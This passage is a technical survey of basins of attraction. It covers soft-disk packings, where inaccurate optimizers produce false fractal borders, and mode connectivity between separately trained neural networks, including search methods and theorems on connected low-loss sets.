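The constant motion of a liquid's particles hides how they are packed. In *Dynamics of structural transitions in liquids*, Stillinger and Weber (1983) removed this motion by taking configurations from running simulations of 32 and 108 particles and moving the particles along the path of steepest descent in energy until they came to rest. They called the resulting packing an inherent structure. *Inherent Structures, Configurational Entropy and Slow Glassy Dynamics* explains that the name stresses the packing's intrinsic nature. All the configurations that flow to the same inherent structure form its basin of attraction under gradient flow.

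This definition separates a cold liquid's vibrations within a basin from its rarer jumps between basins. As *The race to the bottom* (2017) recounts, it also splits the entropy at low temperature into the sum of a configurational part, which depends on the number of basins, and a vibrational part, which depends on the space available within one. Physicists usually calculate the vibrational part from the curvatures at the minimum, as in the ellipsoid formula for low-loss volumes, so they use both definitions of a minimum.

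The volume of a basin is easier to interpret here than in a network. The simulated box has periodic edges, so a particle that leaves on one side comes back on the other, and configuration space is bounded. One can therefore place the particles uniformly at random. Almost every placement flows to some minimum, so the basins fill the space, and each basin's share of the volume is the probability that a random placement reaches its packing.

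### The disks and the reference solver

Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2026), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, simulated N soft disks in a periodic square. Two disks with radii Rᵢ and Rⱼ repel each other only if they overlap. If their centers are a distance r apart, the overlap costs an energy of

V = (1 − r/(Rᵢ + Rⱼ))^(5/2)

Half the radii are close to 1 and half are close to 1.4, with small random differences that keep the disks from crystallizing. Because of these differences, exchanging two disks doesn't produce another copy of the same minimum, unlike exchanging two hidden units in a neural network. Moving all N disks together changes nothing, which leaves 2(N − 1) dimensions, or 30 for 16 disks and 254 for 128. In most of the experiments, the packing fraction φ (the area of the disks divided by the area of the box) was 0.9, above the value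 of about 0.84 at which the disks jam.

Steepest descent is hard to follow in this system because its equations are stiff, meaning that the energy curves sharply in some directions and is nearly flat in others. By the 2/η rule, the step size must stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature, but moving along the flattest direction takes a time of about 1 divided by the smallest curvature. If the two curvatures differ by a factor of a million, the path takes on the order of a million steps.

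An implicit method avoids the 2/η limit by using the slope at the end of the step instead of the slope at its start, but it must solve an equation at every step. In the simplest version, a step along a direction with curvature λ divides the displacement by 1 + ηλ, so the displacement shrinks however large η is.

Suryadevara and colleagues compared many solvers and chose CVODE, an implicit solver that adjusts its step to keep the estimated error below a set tolerance. They tightened the tolerance until the minima reached from a large set of random starting points no longer changed, and used these minima as the reference. Gradient descent with short enough steps reached the same minimum from 98% of the starting points, though it took far longer. Because two such different methods agree, the reference is unlikely to be an artifact of CVODE.

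### How often the fast optimizers are wrong

Most earlier studies had used faster optimizers than steepest descent. FIRE gives the moving point some inertia, so it builds up speed on long slopes. L-BFGS estimates the curvature as well as the slope and jumps towards the bottom of a quadratic bowl with that slope and curvature. Both end at a minimum, but they don't follow the steepest-descent path to it.

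With 8 disks, FIRE found the correct minimum from about 70% of random starts and L-BFGS from about 40%. Their accuracy fell exponentially with the number of disks, and with about 64 or more they almost never found the correct minimum. Gradient descent with a fixed accuracy setting continued to work with somewhat more disks, but its success rate approached zero above 128.

Two-dimensional slices through configuration space show what these errors look like. Suryadevara and colleagues used each pixel as a starting configuration and colored it by the minimum it reached. For 128 disks, the CVODE slice had smooth patches, while the FIRE and L-BFGS slices looked like confetti. None of the 640,000 pixels in either of those two slices reached the correct minimum. Large regions of the gradient descent slice were also wrong, even though it looked reasonably smooth.

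The same problem appeared when the test was repeated with a three-dimensional Lennard-Jones fluid, whose particles attract each other at a distance and repel strongly when close. Accuracy again fell quickly as the number of particles grew. It stayed high only for starts taken from a cold system, which already lie close to a minimum, so the errors arise mostly during long descents.

Lowering the maximum step size doesn't reliably help. *Visualizing Basins of Attraction* (2013) found that adjusting it could partly control the errors, and the usual advice was to keep it small. But for 8 soft disks, L-BFGS reached the correct minimum from 1% of starting points with a very small maximum step and from 62% with a large one.

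FIRE and L-BFGS found the same packings as CVODE but with different frequencies, favoring those with lower energy. The basins that Suryadevara and colleagues measured were also larger under these two optimizers than under CVODE. Because the total volume is fixed, other basins must have been smaller. The measured basins were larger than average, since a random start is more likely to land in a large basin, so the researchers suspect that the optimizers enlarge large basins and shrink small ones.

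### Why a small error changes the destination

Bautista and Corwin (2025), in *Numerically Discovered Inherent States are Always Protocol Dependent in Jammed Packings*, traced such errors to saddles. They ran gradient descent with fixed step sizes from 1,000 random starts in each system. Two runs with step sizes just above and just below a critical value stayed together until they reached a saddle of index 1, then separated and ended in different minima. A run reaches the correct minimum only if its step size is below the critical value for every saddle on the way, and the required step size fell rapidly as they added particles.

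In high dimensions, a random start tends to lie near a border between basins. Bautista and Corwin (2026), in *Slow Dynamics and the Geometry of Jammed Packings*, found that the force points mainly in directions of positive curvature, so the point moves along the border rather than leaving it at once. The energy falls as the point passes saddles with fewer and fewer downhill directions. A small error anywhere along this route can push the point across the border.

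Bautista and Corwin concluded in 2025 that finding inherent structures reliably is "impossible, in practice" for about 64 particles or more, and expected adaptive step sizes to help only marginally. This holds for the simple descent they tested, but CVODE agreed with the reference from more than 98% of starts for up to 1,024 disks. The tolerance it needed tightened from 10⁻⁷ at 64 disks to 10⁻¹¹ at 1,024, roughly as N⁻³, where N is the number of disks. If this trend continued, 10,000 disks would need a tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁴, close to the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Going from 64 to 1,024 disks also multiplies the running time of CVODE by about 1,000, compared with about 64 for the fast optimizers.

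### Fractal borders that came from the optimizer

Physicists had often described basins as fractal. *Energy landscapes, scale-free networks and Apollonian packings*, for example, compares the landscape to an Apollonian packing, in which ever smaller circles fill the gaps between larger ones. Suryadevara and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the box-counting dimension of basin borders. The number of boxes of side ℓ needed to cover a border grows as ℓ^(−d) when ℓ shrinks, and d is 1 for a smooth curve and larger for a fractal one. They averaged over the ten largest basins in slices for 128 disks:

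| Method | Dimension at φ = 0.9 | Dimension at φ = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| CVODE | 1.17 ± 0.05 | 1.10 ± 0.08 |
| Gradient descent | 1.16 ± 0.06 | too slow to measure |
| FIRE | 1.24 ± 0.09 | 1.33 ± 0.09 |
| L-BFGS | 1.34 ± 0.05 | 1.40 ± 0.09 |

The dimension is about 1.1 with the accurate solver, CVODE, and about 1.3 with the fast optimizers. The optimizers also make the borders look rougher near jamming, but there is no clear change with CVODE.

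Random lines through the space of 16 disks give stronger evidence of smooth borders than a slice 800 pixels wide. The slice's value of 1.17 doesn't prove that a border is smooth. Suryadevara and colleagues sampled each line at a million points, then a hundred times more finely at every border. The lengths of the pieces between borders followed a log-normal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so basins have a typical size. Finer sampling never revealed new basins inside the old ones. Part of a broad log-normal distribution looks like a power law, which has no typical size, and the team thinks that earlier studies with too few samples mistook such distributions for power laws.

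The false fractals have been compared to those of Newton's method, which can produce fractal borders where gradient flow has straight ones. For a complex number z, the energy |z³ − 1|² has three minima, at the cube roots of 1. Under gradient flow, z³ moves in a straight line towards 1, so the basins are three 120° wedges with straight borders. Newton's method for z³ = 1 replaces z with z − (z³ − 1)/(3z²) at each step, and its basins have fractal borders. From a start at distance 0.1 from the origin and an angle of 50°, gradient flow goes to the root at 0°, while Newton's method jumps out to a distance of about 33 and ends at the root at −120°.

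The energy determines the borders of the wedges, but the fractal borders are produced by Newton's method. The confetti likewise shows real basins of FIRE and L-BFGS, though not those of steepest descent. The fractal edge that Liang and Montúfar proved for gradient descent with weight decay also comes from the algorithm, so the soft-disk results don't contradict their theorem.

Suryadevara and colleagues warn against using supposedly fractal basins to explain why network training is sensitive to its starting weights. They also count Sohl-Dickstein's maps of network training among the false signs of fractal basins. But those maps show where a particular training procedure converges, so its finite steps are not an error. The criticism does apply if one reads the maps as pictures of the loss.

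A smooth energy also does not guarantee smooth basins. Suryadevara and colleagues cite reports of fractal basins under gradient flow in some constraint satisfaction problems and in the random Lorentz gas, a simplified model of jamming with a single particle. The smoothness of the soft-disk basins is therefore an experimental finding that need not hold in other systems.

### Most of a basin is far from its minimum

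A smooth basin can still have a complicated shape. Studies of packings describe basins with long "tentacles" that hold most of the volume far from the minimum. Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proved this for another system that follows gradient flow, a ring of n oscillators that each pull on their two neighbors. Its stable states differ in the number q of full turns that the phase makes around the ring. For large n, the share of starts that reach state q is approximately

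√(6/(πn)) · e^(−6q²/n)

With 200 oscillators, this gives about 9.8% for q = 0. The largest ball centered on that state that fits inside its basin has a radius of 2.2, but a typical starting point in the basin is about 26 from the state. Groisman recounts that an earlier study sampled only near the stable states and got the wrong law for basin volumes.

The same theorem gives an exact case where the two definitions of a minimum disagree. The attraction shares are the same for every pull that keeps strengthening as the phase difference grows, including one proportional to the difference. With that proportional pull, the Hessian is identical at every stable state, so each state has the same low-energy volume at any given small height above its own minimum. Yet with 200 oscillators, the state with q = 0 attracts about 20 times as many starts as the state with q = 10.

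### Both definitions on either side of jamming

Below the jamming density, the disks have enough room to move without touching, so the minima form flat regions of zero energy. Above this density, most minima are packings with a rigid backbone, in which only a few loose disks, called rattlers, can still move freely.

The two volumes differ greatly below jamming. Placing 128 disks in the box at random at φ = 0.828 produces about 200 overlapping pairs on average, so practically none of the starting configurations are in the zero-energy set. But that set's basin of attraction covers most of the slice that Suryadevara and colleagues drew at this density. They labeled all zero-energy states "fluid" without checking whether zero-energy paths connect them, so their maps don't show how many low-energy components there are.

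As the density φ rises, jammed basins replace the fluid region, and they fill the whole slice at about φ = 0.84. The basins are most numerous near this density, and further compression merges them. FIRE and L-BFGS find jammed states less often than CVODE at every density, but using them changes the estimated jamming point for very large systems only slightly, from 0.8415 to about 0.842.

A packing without rattlers is an isolated minimum, apart from shifts of the whole system. Each rattler adds two flat directions, which turn the minimum into a valley. By the same argument as for networks with flat directions, a packing with more rattlers has a larger low-energy volume than one with fewer, provided the energy cutoff is close enough to the minimum.

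### What applies to neural networks

Suryadevara and colleagues expect smooth basins in a much broader family of systems, but they tested only particles. A working group at the Santa Fe Institute hypothesizes that network minima that generalize well have basins with far-reaching tentacles, while bad minima have small, bounded ones.

Minima are also harder to count and measure in networks, which have an unbounded parameter space, interchangeable hidden units and large valleys.

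The standard of correctness also differs. A physicist who uses FIRE to find an inherent structure wants the endpoint of steepest descent, and any other endpoint is an error. Someone who trains a network with Adam or with small random batches wants a network that works well, even if training ends somewhere that gradient flow would not. The experiments with disks show that two optimizers can find the same minima with different frequencies, so even an exact volume for a gradient-flow basin would not give the probability that Adam reaches it. Estimating that probability requires running Adam itself from many random starts.

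## Image classifiers trained separately and joined by low-loss paths

Until 2018, many researchers pictured the trained solutions of a neural network as separate points with regions of high loss between them. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) traces this picture to two observations. The number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of weights, even in simple networks, and the loss is high on the straight line between two separately trained networks.

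The high loss on the line doesn't rule out a low-loss path, because a straight line can leave a curved valley, as it did in the two-weight network. Finding out whether a larger network has such a path requires a search. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) reports a search in a network with 136 weights that followed a low-loss path from a local minimum to a global one. The valley was so sharply curved that points interpolated between neighboring points on the path had a much larger loss, and the paper calls the landscape extremely difficult for gradient descent to traverse.

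A year later, two teams independently found paths between much larger image classifiers along which the loss barely rose. This established mode connectivity in networks of practical size.

### Training a curve between two networks

Garipov and colleagues trained two networks from different random weights and called the results w₁ and w₂. They joined them with a quadratic Bézier curve, whose shape depends on one adjustable point p:

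φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)p + t²w₂, with t between 0 and 1

The curve leaves w₁ in the direction of p and bends to reach w₂. Since p is itself a full list of weights, the curve has as many adjustable numbers as the network. At each training step, the procedure draws a random t, computes the loss of the network at φ(t) on a batch of examples, and moves p to lower that loss while keeping the ends fixed. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss along the curve. A pass through the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training. The team also tried a chain of two straight segments that meet at p.

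The experiments used VGG-16, a 16-layer network without shortcut connections, and several ResNets, which are much deeper and have shortcut connections. The data were CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100. For each path, the table gives the highest training loss and test error at the ends, and the highest anywhere along the path.

| Network and data | Measure | Ends | Straight line | Bézier curve | Chain with one bend |
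|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | training loss | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| | test error | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | training loss | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| | test error | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | training loss | 0.035 | 2.20 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| | test error | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | training loss | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 0.109 |
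| | test error | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Networks on the straight line between two trained VGG-16 networks do no better than guessing among ten classes. A path with one bend avoids almost all of this rise in error. The path is not unique, since two paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 apart, while the two networks were 50 apart.

Rescaling the ReLU units cannot explain these paths. The loss in the table includes a penalty on large weights, which removes the rescaling valleys. The networks along the curve also make different predictions, which rescaling alone would not cause. Averaging the outputs of several networks helps only if they make different mistakes, and for ResNet-164, averaging the outputs of the network at one end and the network 40% of the way along worked as well as averaging those of the two end networks.

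Low error alone would have been too weak a criterion. In a ReLU network without batch normalization (which rescales each layer's outputs), multiplying the weights of every layer by t and the biases of layer i by tⁱ multiplies the output of an n-layer network by tⁿ. The predicted class therefore stays the same for every t above zero, so any two such networks can be connected through the origin without losing accuracy on the way there. The loss rises along this path, however, and for ten classes it reaches log 10 ≈ 2.3 at the origin, where every class gets the same probability.

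### Stretching a band between two networks

The curve procedure lowers the average loss along a path, but the threshold at which two low-loss components merge depends on the highest loss. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, therefore looked for the path whose peak is as low as possible. They adapted the nudged elastic band, a method that chemists use to find the easiest route for a reaction:

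1. Place a few copies of the network, called pivots, at equal distances on the straight line between the two trained networks.
2. Compute the loss gradient at each pivot, remove the part that points along the path, and move the pivot downhill in the remaining directions. Without this removal, the pivots would slide off the high ground towards the ends, where the loss is already low.
3. Space the pivots evenly again, and repeat both steps 1,000 or 2,000 times.
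4. Measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighboring pivots, and insert a new pivot where it is well above the interpolated value.
5. Run 14 such cycles, reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001.

The method can get stuck on a path whose peak loss isn't the lowest possible. Draxler and colleagues reduced this problem by training ten networks of each kind and combining the paths between them. If the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.03 and the path from B to C at 0.05, the joined path from A to C peaks at 0.05. Nine paths that link all ten networks therefore give an upper bound on the lowest possible peak loss for each of the 45 pairs. The team kept replacing the worst of the nine paths with a better one where it could.

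| Network and data | Training loss at the ends | Average peak on the paths | Test error at the ends | Average peak test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 26.3% | 27.7% |

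Each layer in a DenseNet passes its output to the next layer and to many later ones. Draxler and colleagues plot the loss along two routes between a pair of DenseNets. The loss rises and then falls along the straight line, but stays nearly flat along the low-loss path.

Whether these barriers are small depends on what they are compared with. The peak loss for DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100 is eight times the loss at the ends of the path, but an untrained network has a loss of 4.6 on this data. During training, a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 first gets below the peak loss on its paths, 0.298, after 71 of 136 passes through the data, so the worst networks on those paths fit the training data about as well as one halfway through training. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 first gets below the peak for its paths after 104 of 136 passes.

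To explain why spare capacity removes barriers, Draxler and colleagues use a network with two hidden units that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Exchanging the two units gives another solution, but on any path between the two solutions the network must misclassify at least one input. With a third unit, the network can make the exchange while still classifying every input correctly. The third unit replaces the second while the second changes into a copy of the first, and then the first replaces the third, which switches off again.

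Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all the weights with a loss below some low threshold form a single connected component.

### From paths to regions

In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) extended the search from curves, which have no volume, to simplexes. A simplex is the region spanned by a set of corner points, such as a triangle for three points, a tetrahedron for four, and the higher-dimensional equivalents for more.

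Some corners of the simplexes are trained networks that stay fixed, and the others are connecting points that the procedure trains one at a time. Each training step draws five networks at random from the simplexes and reduces L − λ log V, where L is the average loss of the five networks, V is the volume of the simplexes, and λ is a small constant. The second term favors larger simplexes, because the average loss alone could be low just because the corners had moved close together.

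Benton and colleagues joined seven VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 through nine connecting points, using 12 simplexes that share corners. To estimate the dimension of the low-loss region, they took two trained networks and kept adding connecting points. With up to ten points, the simplexes had a substantial volume, at most about 10⁵, and all 25 networks sampled from each construction classified more than 98% of the training images correctly. The volume fell to about 10⁻⁴ with an eleventh point, which added almost no new direction.

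Benton and colleagues conclude that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. This bound is probably very loose, since counting equations suggests far more dimensions for a large network. The volumes they report are measured within the simplexes. A ten-dimensional simplex has zero volume in a parameter space of millions of dimensions, just as a sheet without thickness has zero volume in a room, so these volumes can't be used as the low-loss share of the whole space.

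### Moving one layer at a time

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues report in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2026) that the 2018 methods are less reliable than their published results suggest. They ran the elastic band code four times with its standard settings on pairs of ResNet-20 networks. Peak losses along the paths ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, compared with the published average of 0.032. That average covers only the best links among ten networks, which may explain part of the difference.

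Tian and colleagues criticize the curve method's released code. Its training script uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights unless the user changes the seed. Two VGG-16 networks trained with the default script had strongly aligned weights in most layers. When Tian and colleagues changed the seed, the two networks' weights were almost perpendicular in every layer, and the loss along the curve between them peaked above 1.15. Garipov and colleagues state that they used different initializations, and they ran their curve experiments in other software, so this result does not show that their published pairs were related. But the failure to find a low-loss curve after changing the seed is evidence that the method depends on details of the setup.

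Tian and colleagues' own method walks from one trained network to another in small steps. Each step has four parts:

1. Move the weights of selected layers slightly towards those of the target network.
2. Rescale each of these layers so that its weights have the same variance as at the start.
3. Train for a limited number of steps, until the loss is below a chosen threshold.
4. Rescale again, and take the result as the next point on the path.

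Rescaling is necessary because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 0.71 times as long as either, and a network whose weights are too small is hard to train further. The choice of layers matters even more. Moving all the layers at once works for LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, but fails for ResNet-18. The method therefore starts with a few layers and adds the others in stages, usually from the input towards the output.

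The search connected ResNets, DenseNets, VGG networks, several newer architectures and a small image transformer. Tian and colleagues repeated the main CIFAR-10 experiments on at least ten pairs of networks, with very similar results, but ran those on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class version of ImageNet only once or three times each. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training loss along the path peaked at about 0.04. They brought the peak below 0.006 by tuning the search and starting from networks trained for longer. They also measured the loss on the short lines between successive points on the path for three combinations of network and data, and it stayed low.

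Networks trained with different weight decay have layers with different weight norms. A second procedure connects them by first moving one network towards the origin, retraining it along the way, until the norms match. This worked for pairs that differed in both weight decay and learning rate.

Tian and colleagues conjecture that all solutions found by stochastic gradient descent lie in one connected low-loss set, whatever the random seed or training settings. Their evidence is stronger than what Draxler and colleagues had in 2018, because it covers more architectures and the method rarely fails. But they tested only a finite number of pairs of solutions, on small image datasets, and they acknowledge that no existing theory supports the conjecture for networks like these.

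### Solutions joined through a center

A connected low-loss set can be narrow and winding or broad. In *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, Lin, Li and Wu (2024) found evidence for an intermediate, star-shaped set. One central solution connects to many others by straight lines of low loss, even though the straight lines between most of those others cross a loss barrier.

The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units that imitates a teacher with M units. The network's output is the unweighted sum of its hidden units, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. At zero loss, each hidden unit is either switched off or a scaled copy of one teacher unit, and the scales of all the copies of a teacher unit add up to 1. The straight line between two solutions stays at zero loss exactly when no unit copies one teacher unit in the first solution and a different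 one in the second.

This rule shows how to build a center for k given solutions. For each teacher unit, look for a learner unit that copies it in all k solutions. If there is one for every teacher unit, the center keeps these M units at full scale and switches off all the others, and the line from the center to each solution then satisfies the rule. A given learner unit copies a given teacher unit in all k randomly drawn solutions with a chance of roughly 1/Mᵏ, so a wide network is likely to contain the units that are needed. Lin and colleagues prove that a center exists with a probability of at least

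1 − M(1 − 1/Mᵏ)^(m − kM)

For a teacher with four units, a width of about 100 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that two random solutions have a center. For five solutions, a width of about 6,150 is enough. Narrower networks may also have centers. Lin and colleagues report that networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show the same star shape.

They also compared the length of the shortest path within the set of solutions to the straight-line distance. For two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the ratio fell towards 1 as the width grew. For solutions drawn uniformly from the whole set, they proved only an upper limit on the ratio that doesn't shrink with width. They attribute the difference to training, which tends to find solutions that rely mostly on a few units. The curves and chains that Garipov and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 were between 1.3 and 3.5 times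 as long as the straight line.

In a star-shaped set, the size of a star region depends on the point from which it is measured. Straight lines from the center reach all the solutions at the tips, while lines from a tip may reach the center but not the other tips. The networks that training finds are mostly at the tips, since the straight lines between these networks have barriers.

### From one path to one minimum

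If the loss on a path between two networks never exceeds 0.081, the networks lie in the same low-loss component at every threshold of 0.081 or more. At a lower threshold, another path may connect them, or they may be in separate components. For the DenseNets on CIFAR-100, it is unknown which is true at thresholds between 0.010, the loss at the ends of the path, and 0.081. Further searching can lower the upper limit of this range by finding a path with a lower maximum loss, as Tian and colleagues did for ResNet-18, but a failed search does not prove that a barrier exists. With cross-entropy and no penalty on the weights, further training can keep lowering the loss at the ends, and it is then also unknown whether the networks are connected at those lower thresholds.

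A low-loss path also doesn't establish how wide the low-loss region around it is. If the loss on the path is strictly below the threshold, some tube around the path is below it too, because the loss is continuous. But the tube may be far thinner than the regions at its ends. If it is half as wide as they are in each of 1,000 perpendicular directions, its cross-section is smaller than theirs by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The simplexes found by Benton and colleagues rule out a thin tube in about ten directions, but it could still be thin in the others.

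Training may therefore never follow the connecting path. The gradient doesn't push the weights in either direction along a level path, and random noise is unlikely to carry them through a narrow passage. Tian and colleagues had to pull the weights towards a known target and repair the loss after every step. For ResNet-18, this took the equivalent of 3,584 to 35,840 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to train one of the networks. A path between two solutions shows that they belong to the same sublevel component at some threshold, but it gives no evidence that a training run could move from one to the other.

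### Connected networks that use different cues

Two image classifiers can have the same low loss but rely on different features. One might recognize a cow by its shape and the other by the grass behind it, and both methods work as long as cows stand on grass. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether low-loss paths connect such networks.

A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 images that each contained a small box, placed at a position that depended on the class. The network learned to rely on the box when its position matched the class closely enough. Another ResNet-18, trained without boxes, ignored them. Both networks classify images with correctly placed boxes well, but moving the boxes to random positions greatly reduces the first network's accuracy and does not change the second's.

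Quadratic curves connected the two networks with little loss of accuracy on images with correct boxes, but straight lines did not, even after the team reordered one network's hidden units to match the other's. So a single low-loss set can contain networks that behave very differently on new data. The set's connectedness also holds only for the dataset that defines the loss. On images with random boxes, the first network has a high loss, so it isn't in the low-loss set.

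Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no low-loss straight line joins two solutions, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering hidden units, the solutions must rely on different cues. They prove this only for a simplified model with one hidden layer. The converse does not hold in general, because in linear regression a zero-loss straight line joins any two exact solutions, whatever inputs they use.

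They trained networks on data in which 60% of the images had boxes, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. At a moderate learning rate, the fine-tuned network's test accuracy was 98.4% with correct boxes, 75.7% without boxes and only 23.6% with random ones, so it still relied on the box. The team then added one term to the loss that created a barrier on the straight line back to the original network, and another that made the network represent images with and without boxes similarly. Accuracy was then 71.5% with correct boxes, 74.1% without boxes and 73.4% with random ones, so the box no longer made much difference.

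Connected solutions can also differ on ordinary test data. Along Garipov and colleagues' chain between two Wide ResNets, the test error rises from 4.6% to 10.4% while the training loss barely changes. Along Tian and colleagues' paths for ResNet-18, the test loss rises while the training loss stays low.

### The dispute over the word "basin"

Draxler and colleagues concluded that the minima of a network are better described as points on one connected manifold than as the bottoms of distinct valleys. On this view, "basin" is the wrong word because it suggests a lowest point with higher ground on every side, whereas the critical points of a large network generally lie along valleys and are not isolated. Counting basins by their lowest points would then mean counting points in a continuum. Draxler and colleagues add that low-loss paths between unrelated networks imply a greater number of nearly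 flat directions than rescaling can explain.

An attraction basin does not require an isolated bowl, although the objection is right about isolated bowls. Different parts of a single valley can have their own attraction basins, as in the two-weight network. In the larger example, training on images with reliable boxes leads to networks that use the box, even though a low-loss curve connects them to networks that don't. That training procedure therefore takes few, if any, random starts to the part of the low-loss set where networks don't rely on the box.

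A connected low-loss set can contain more than one linear basin. Two tips of a star belong to the same low-loss component, but they are in different linear basins because there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them. If Lubana and colleagues' conjecture is right, such a barrier can indicate that the two networks have learned different things, which a curved path between them would not reveal.

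If all separately trained solutions form one low-loss component, that component attracts nearly every start from which training succeeds, and there is no second component whose volume can be compared with it. Comparing the volumes of two trained networks then requires a rule for dividing the component, such as the cue they use, their sharpness or the straight lines that reach them. Different rules can give different volume ratios for the same two networks.

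## Networks wide enough for connected low-loss sets to be proved

A search for a low-loss path can show that two particular networks share a component at one threshold. For networks with at least one very wide layer, some theorems prove this for every pair and every threshold. "Very wide" usually means that the layer has more hidden units than there are training examples.

### How a spare unit joins two branches

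One extra hidden unit joins the two branches of the two-weight network, much as a third unit allowed the exchange in the XOR network. With the extra unit, the output is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, and the correct answer is still 1. If the second unit starts switched off, with u₂ = v₂ = 0, five straight moves lead from u₁ = v₁ = 1 to u₁ = v₁ = −1 at zero loss:

1. Change u₂ from 0 to −1.
2. Move v₁ from 1 to 0 and v₂ from 0 to −1 at the same time.
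3. Change u₁ from 1 to −1.
4. Move v₁ from 0 to −1 and v₂ from −1 to 0 at the same time.
5. Change u₂ back to 0.

Moves 1, 3 and 5 don't change the loss because a unit with no outgoing weight doesn't affect the output, whatever its incoming weight. Moves 2 and 4 transfer the output from one unit to the other. In larger networks, the loss during such a transfer never exceeds the higher of its values at the start and end, because squared error and cross-entropy are convex functions of the last layer's weights. Most connectivity proofs combine these two kinds of move.

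Without the spare unit, u₁ would have to pass through zero, where the output is wrong. Similarly, the determinant of a layer's square weight matrix can change sign along a continuous path only by passing through zero, where the matrix loses rank. Exchanging two hidden units swaps two rows of the matrix, which flips the determinant's sign.

### Nearly connected at large width

Freeman and Bruna (2016) proved in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* that networks without activation functions have connected sublevel sets if every hidden layer is wider than the narrower of the input and output layers. ReLU networks can have disconnected sublevel sets. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs form two clusters in the plane and the network has two hidden units. Swapping the units of a low-loss network gives another low-loss network, but every path between the two passes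 through a weight matrix of rank 1, where the squared error is at least ½.

Their main theorem limits how high such a barrier can be in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units. If two networks each have a loss of at most c, they are connected by a path along which the loss never exceeds the larger of c and a gap ε. The path first frees some of the units by dropping them or merging them with similar ones. It then builds the best possible small network in the freed units, transfers the output to it, and follows the same steps in reverse to reach the second network. Merging two units raises the loss only slightly when their weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, and such pairs become more common as m grows.

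For n inputs and m units, the gap shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/n), up to a constant. By this bound, halving the gap takes 2ⁿ times as many units, or about 1,000 times as many for ten inputs and 10²³⁶ times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The sublevel sets become connected at all thresholds only in the limit of infinite width. The theorem concerns the average loss over the whole data distribution, with a penalty on the output weights. Freeman and Bruna caution that the limit needs a separate analysis for a finite training set, because the number of units outgrows the number of examples.

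### From independent data to a wide first layer

Quynh Nguyen proved exact connectedness for finite training sets in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*. The theorems concern fully connected networks and N training examples, under four assumptions:

- The examples are all different, and the loss is a convex function of the network's outputs, with no penalty on the weights.
- The activation is strictly monotonic and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number, satisfies this condition, but ReLU doesn't.
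- The activation is not a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. Every continuous piecewise linear activation with at least one bend satisfies this.
- The layers get strictly narrower towards the output, starting from a layer that depends on the theorem.

The simplest case is that of linearly independent inputs, where no input is a weighted sum of the others. The first layer can then give the N examples any values at all. Because the activation is invertible and the layers get narrower, one can pick the network's outputs for all N examples, fix the later layers at full rank, and work backwards to a first layer that produces those outputs. This gives a path between any two networks in the same sublevel set:

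1. Change each network at constant loss until its later layers have full rank and its first layer is the one obtained by working backwards.
2. Move the later layers of one network to those of the other, adjusting the first layer so that the outputs stay the same.
3. Choose outputs at least as good as those of both networks, and move each network's outputs to them in a straight line by changing only the first layer.

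Step 2 requires a path through full-rank matrices. One always exists because the matrices aren't square and so have no determinant that could change sign. In step 3, convexity keeps the loss below the threshold. Each component also extends to infinity, since one can scale up the second layer without limit and recompute the first.

Real inputs are rarely linearly independent. MNIST has 60,000 training images of only 784 pixels each, so most of the images are weighted sums of others. If a hidden layer has at least N units, however, any component of the set where the loss is strictly below a threshold contains a point at which this layer maps the N training examples to linearly independent vectors. These vectors serve as the data for the rest of the network, so the first case applies. Every such component therefore contains networks whose loss is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value,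 though there may still be several components.

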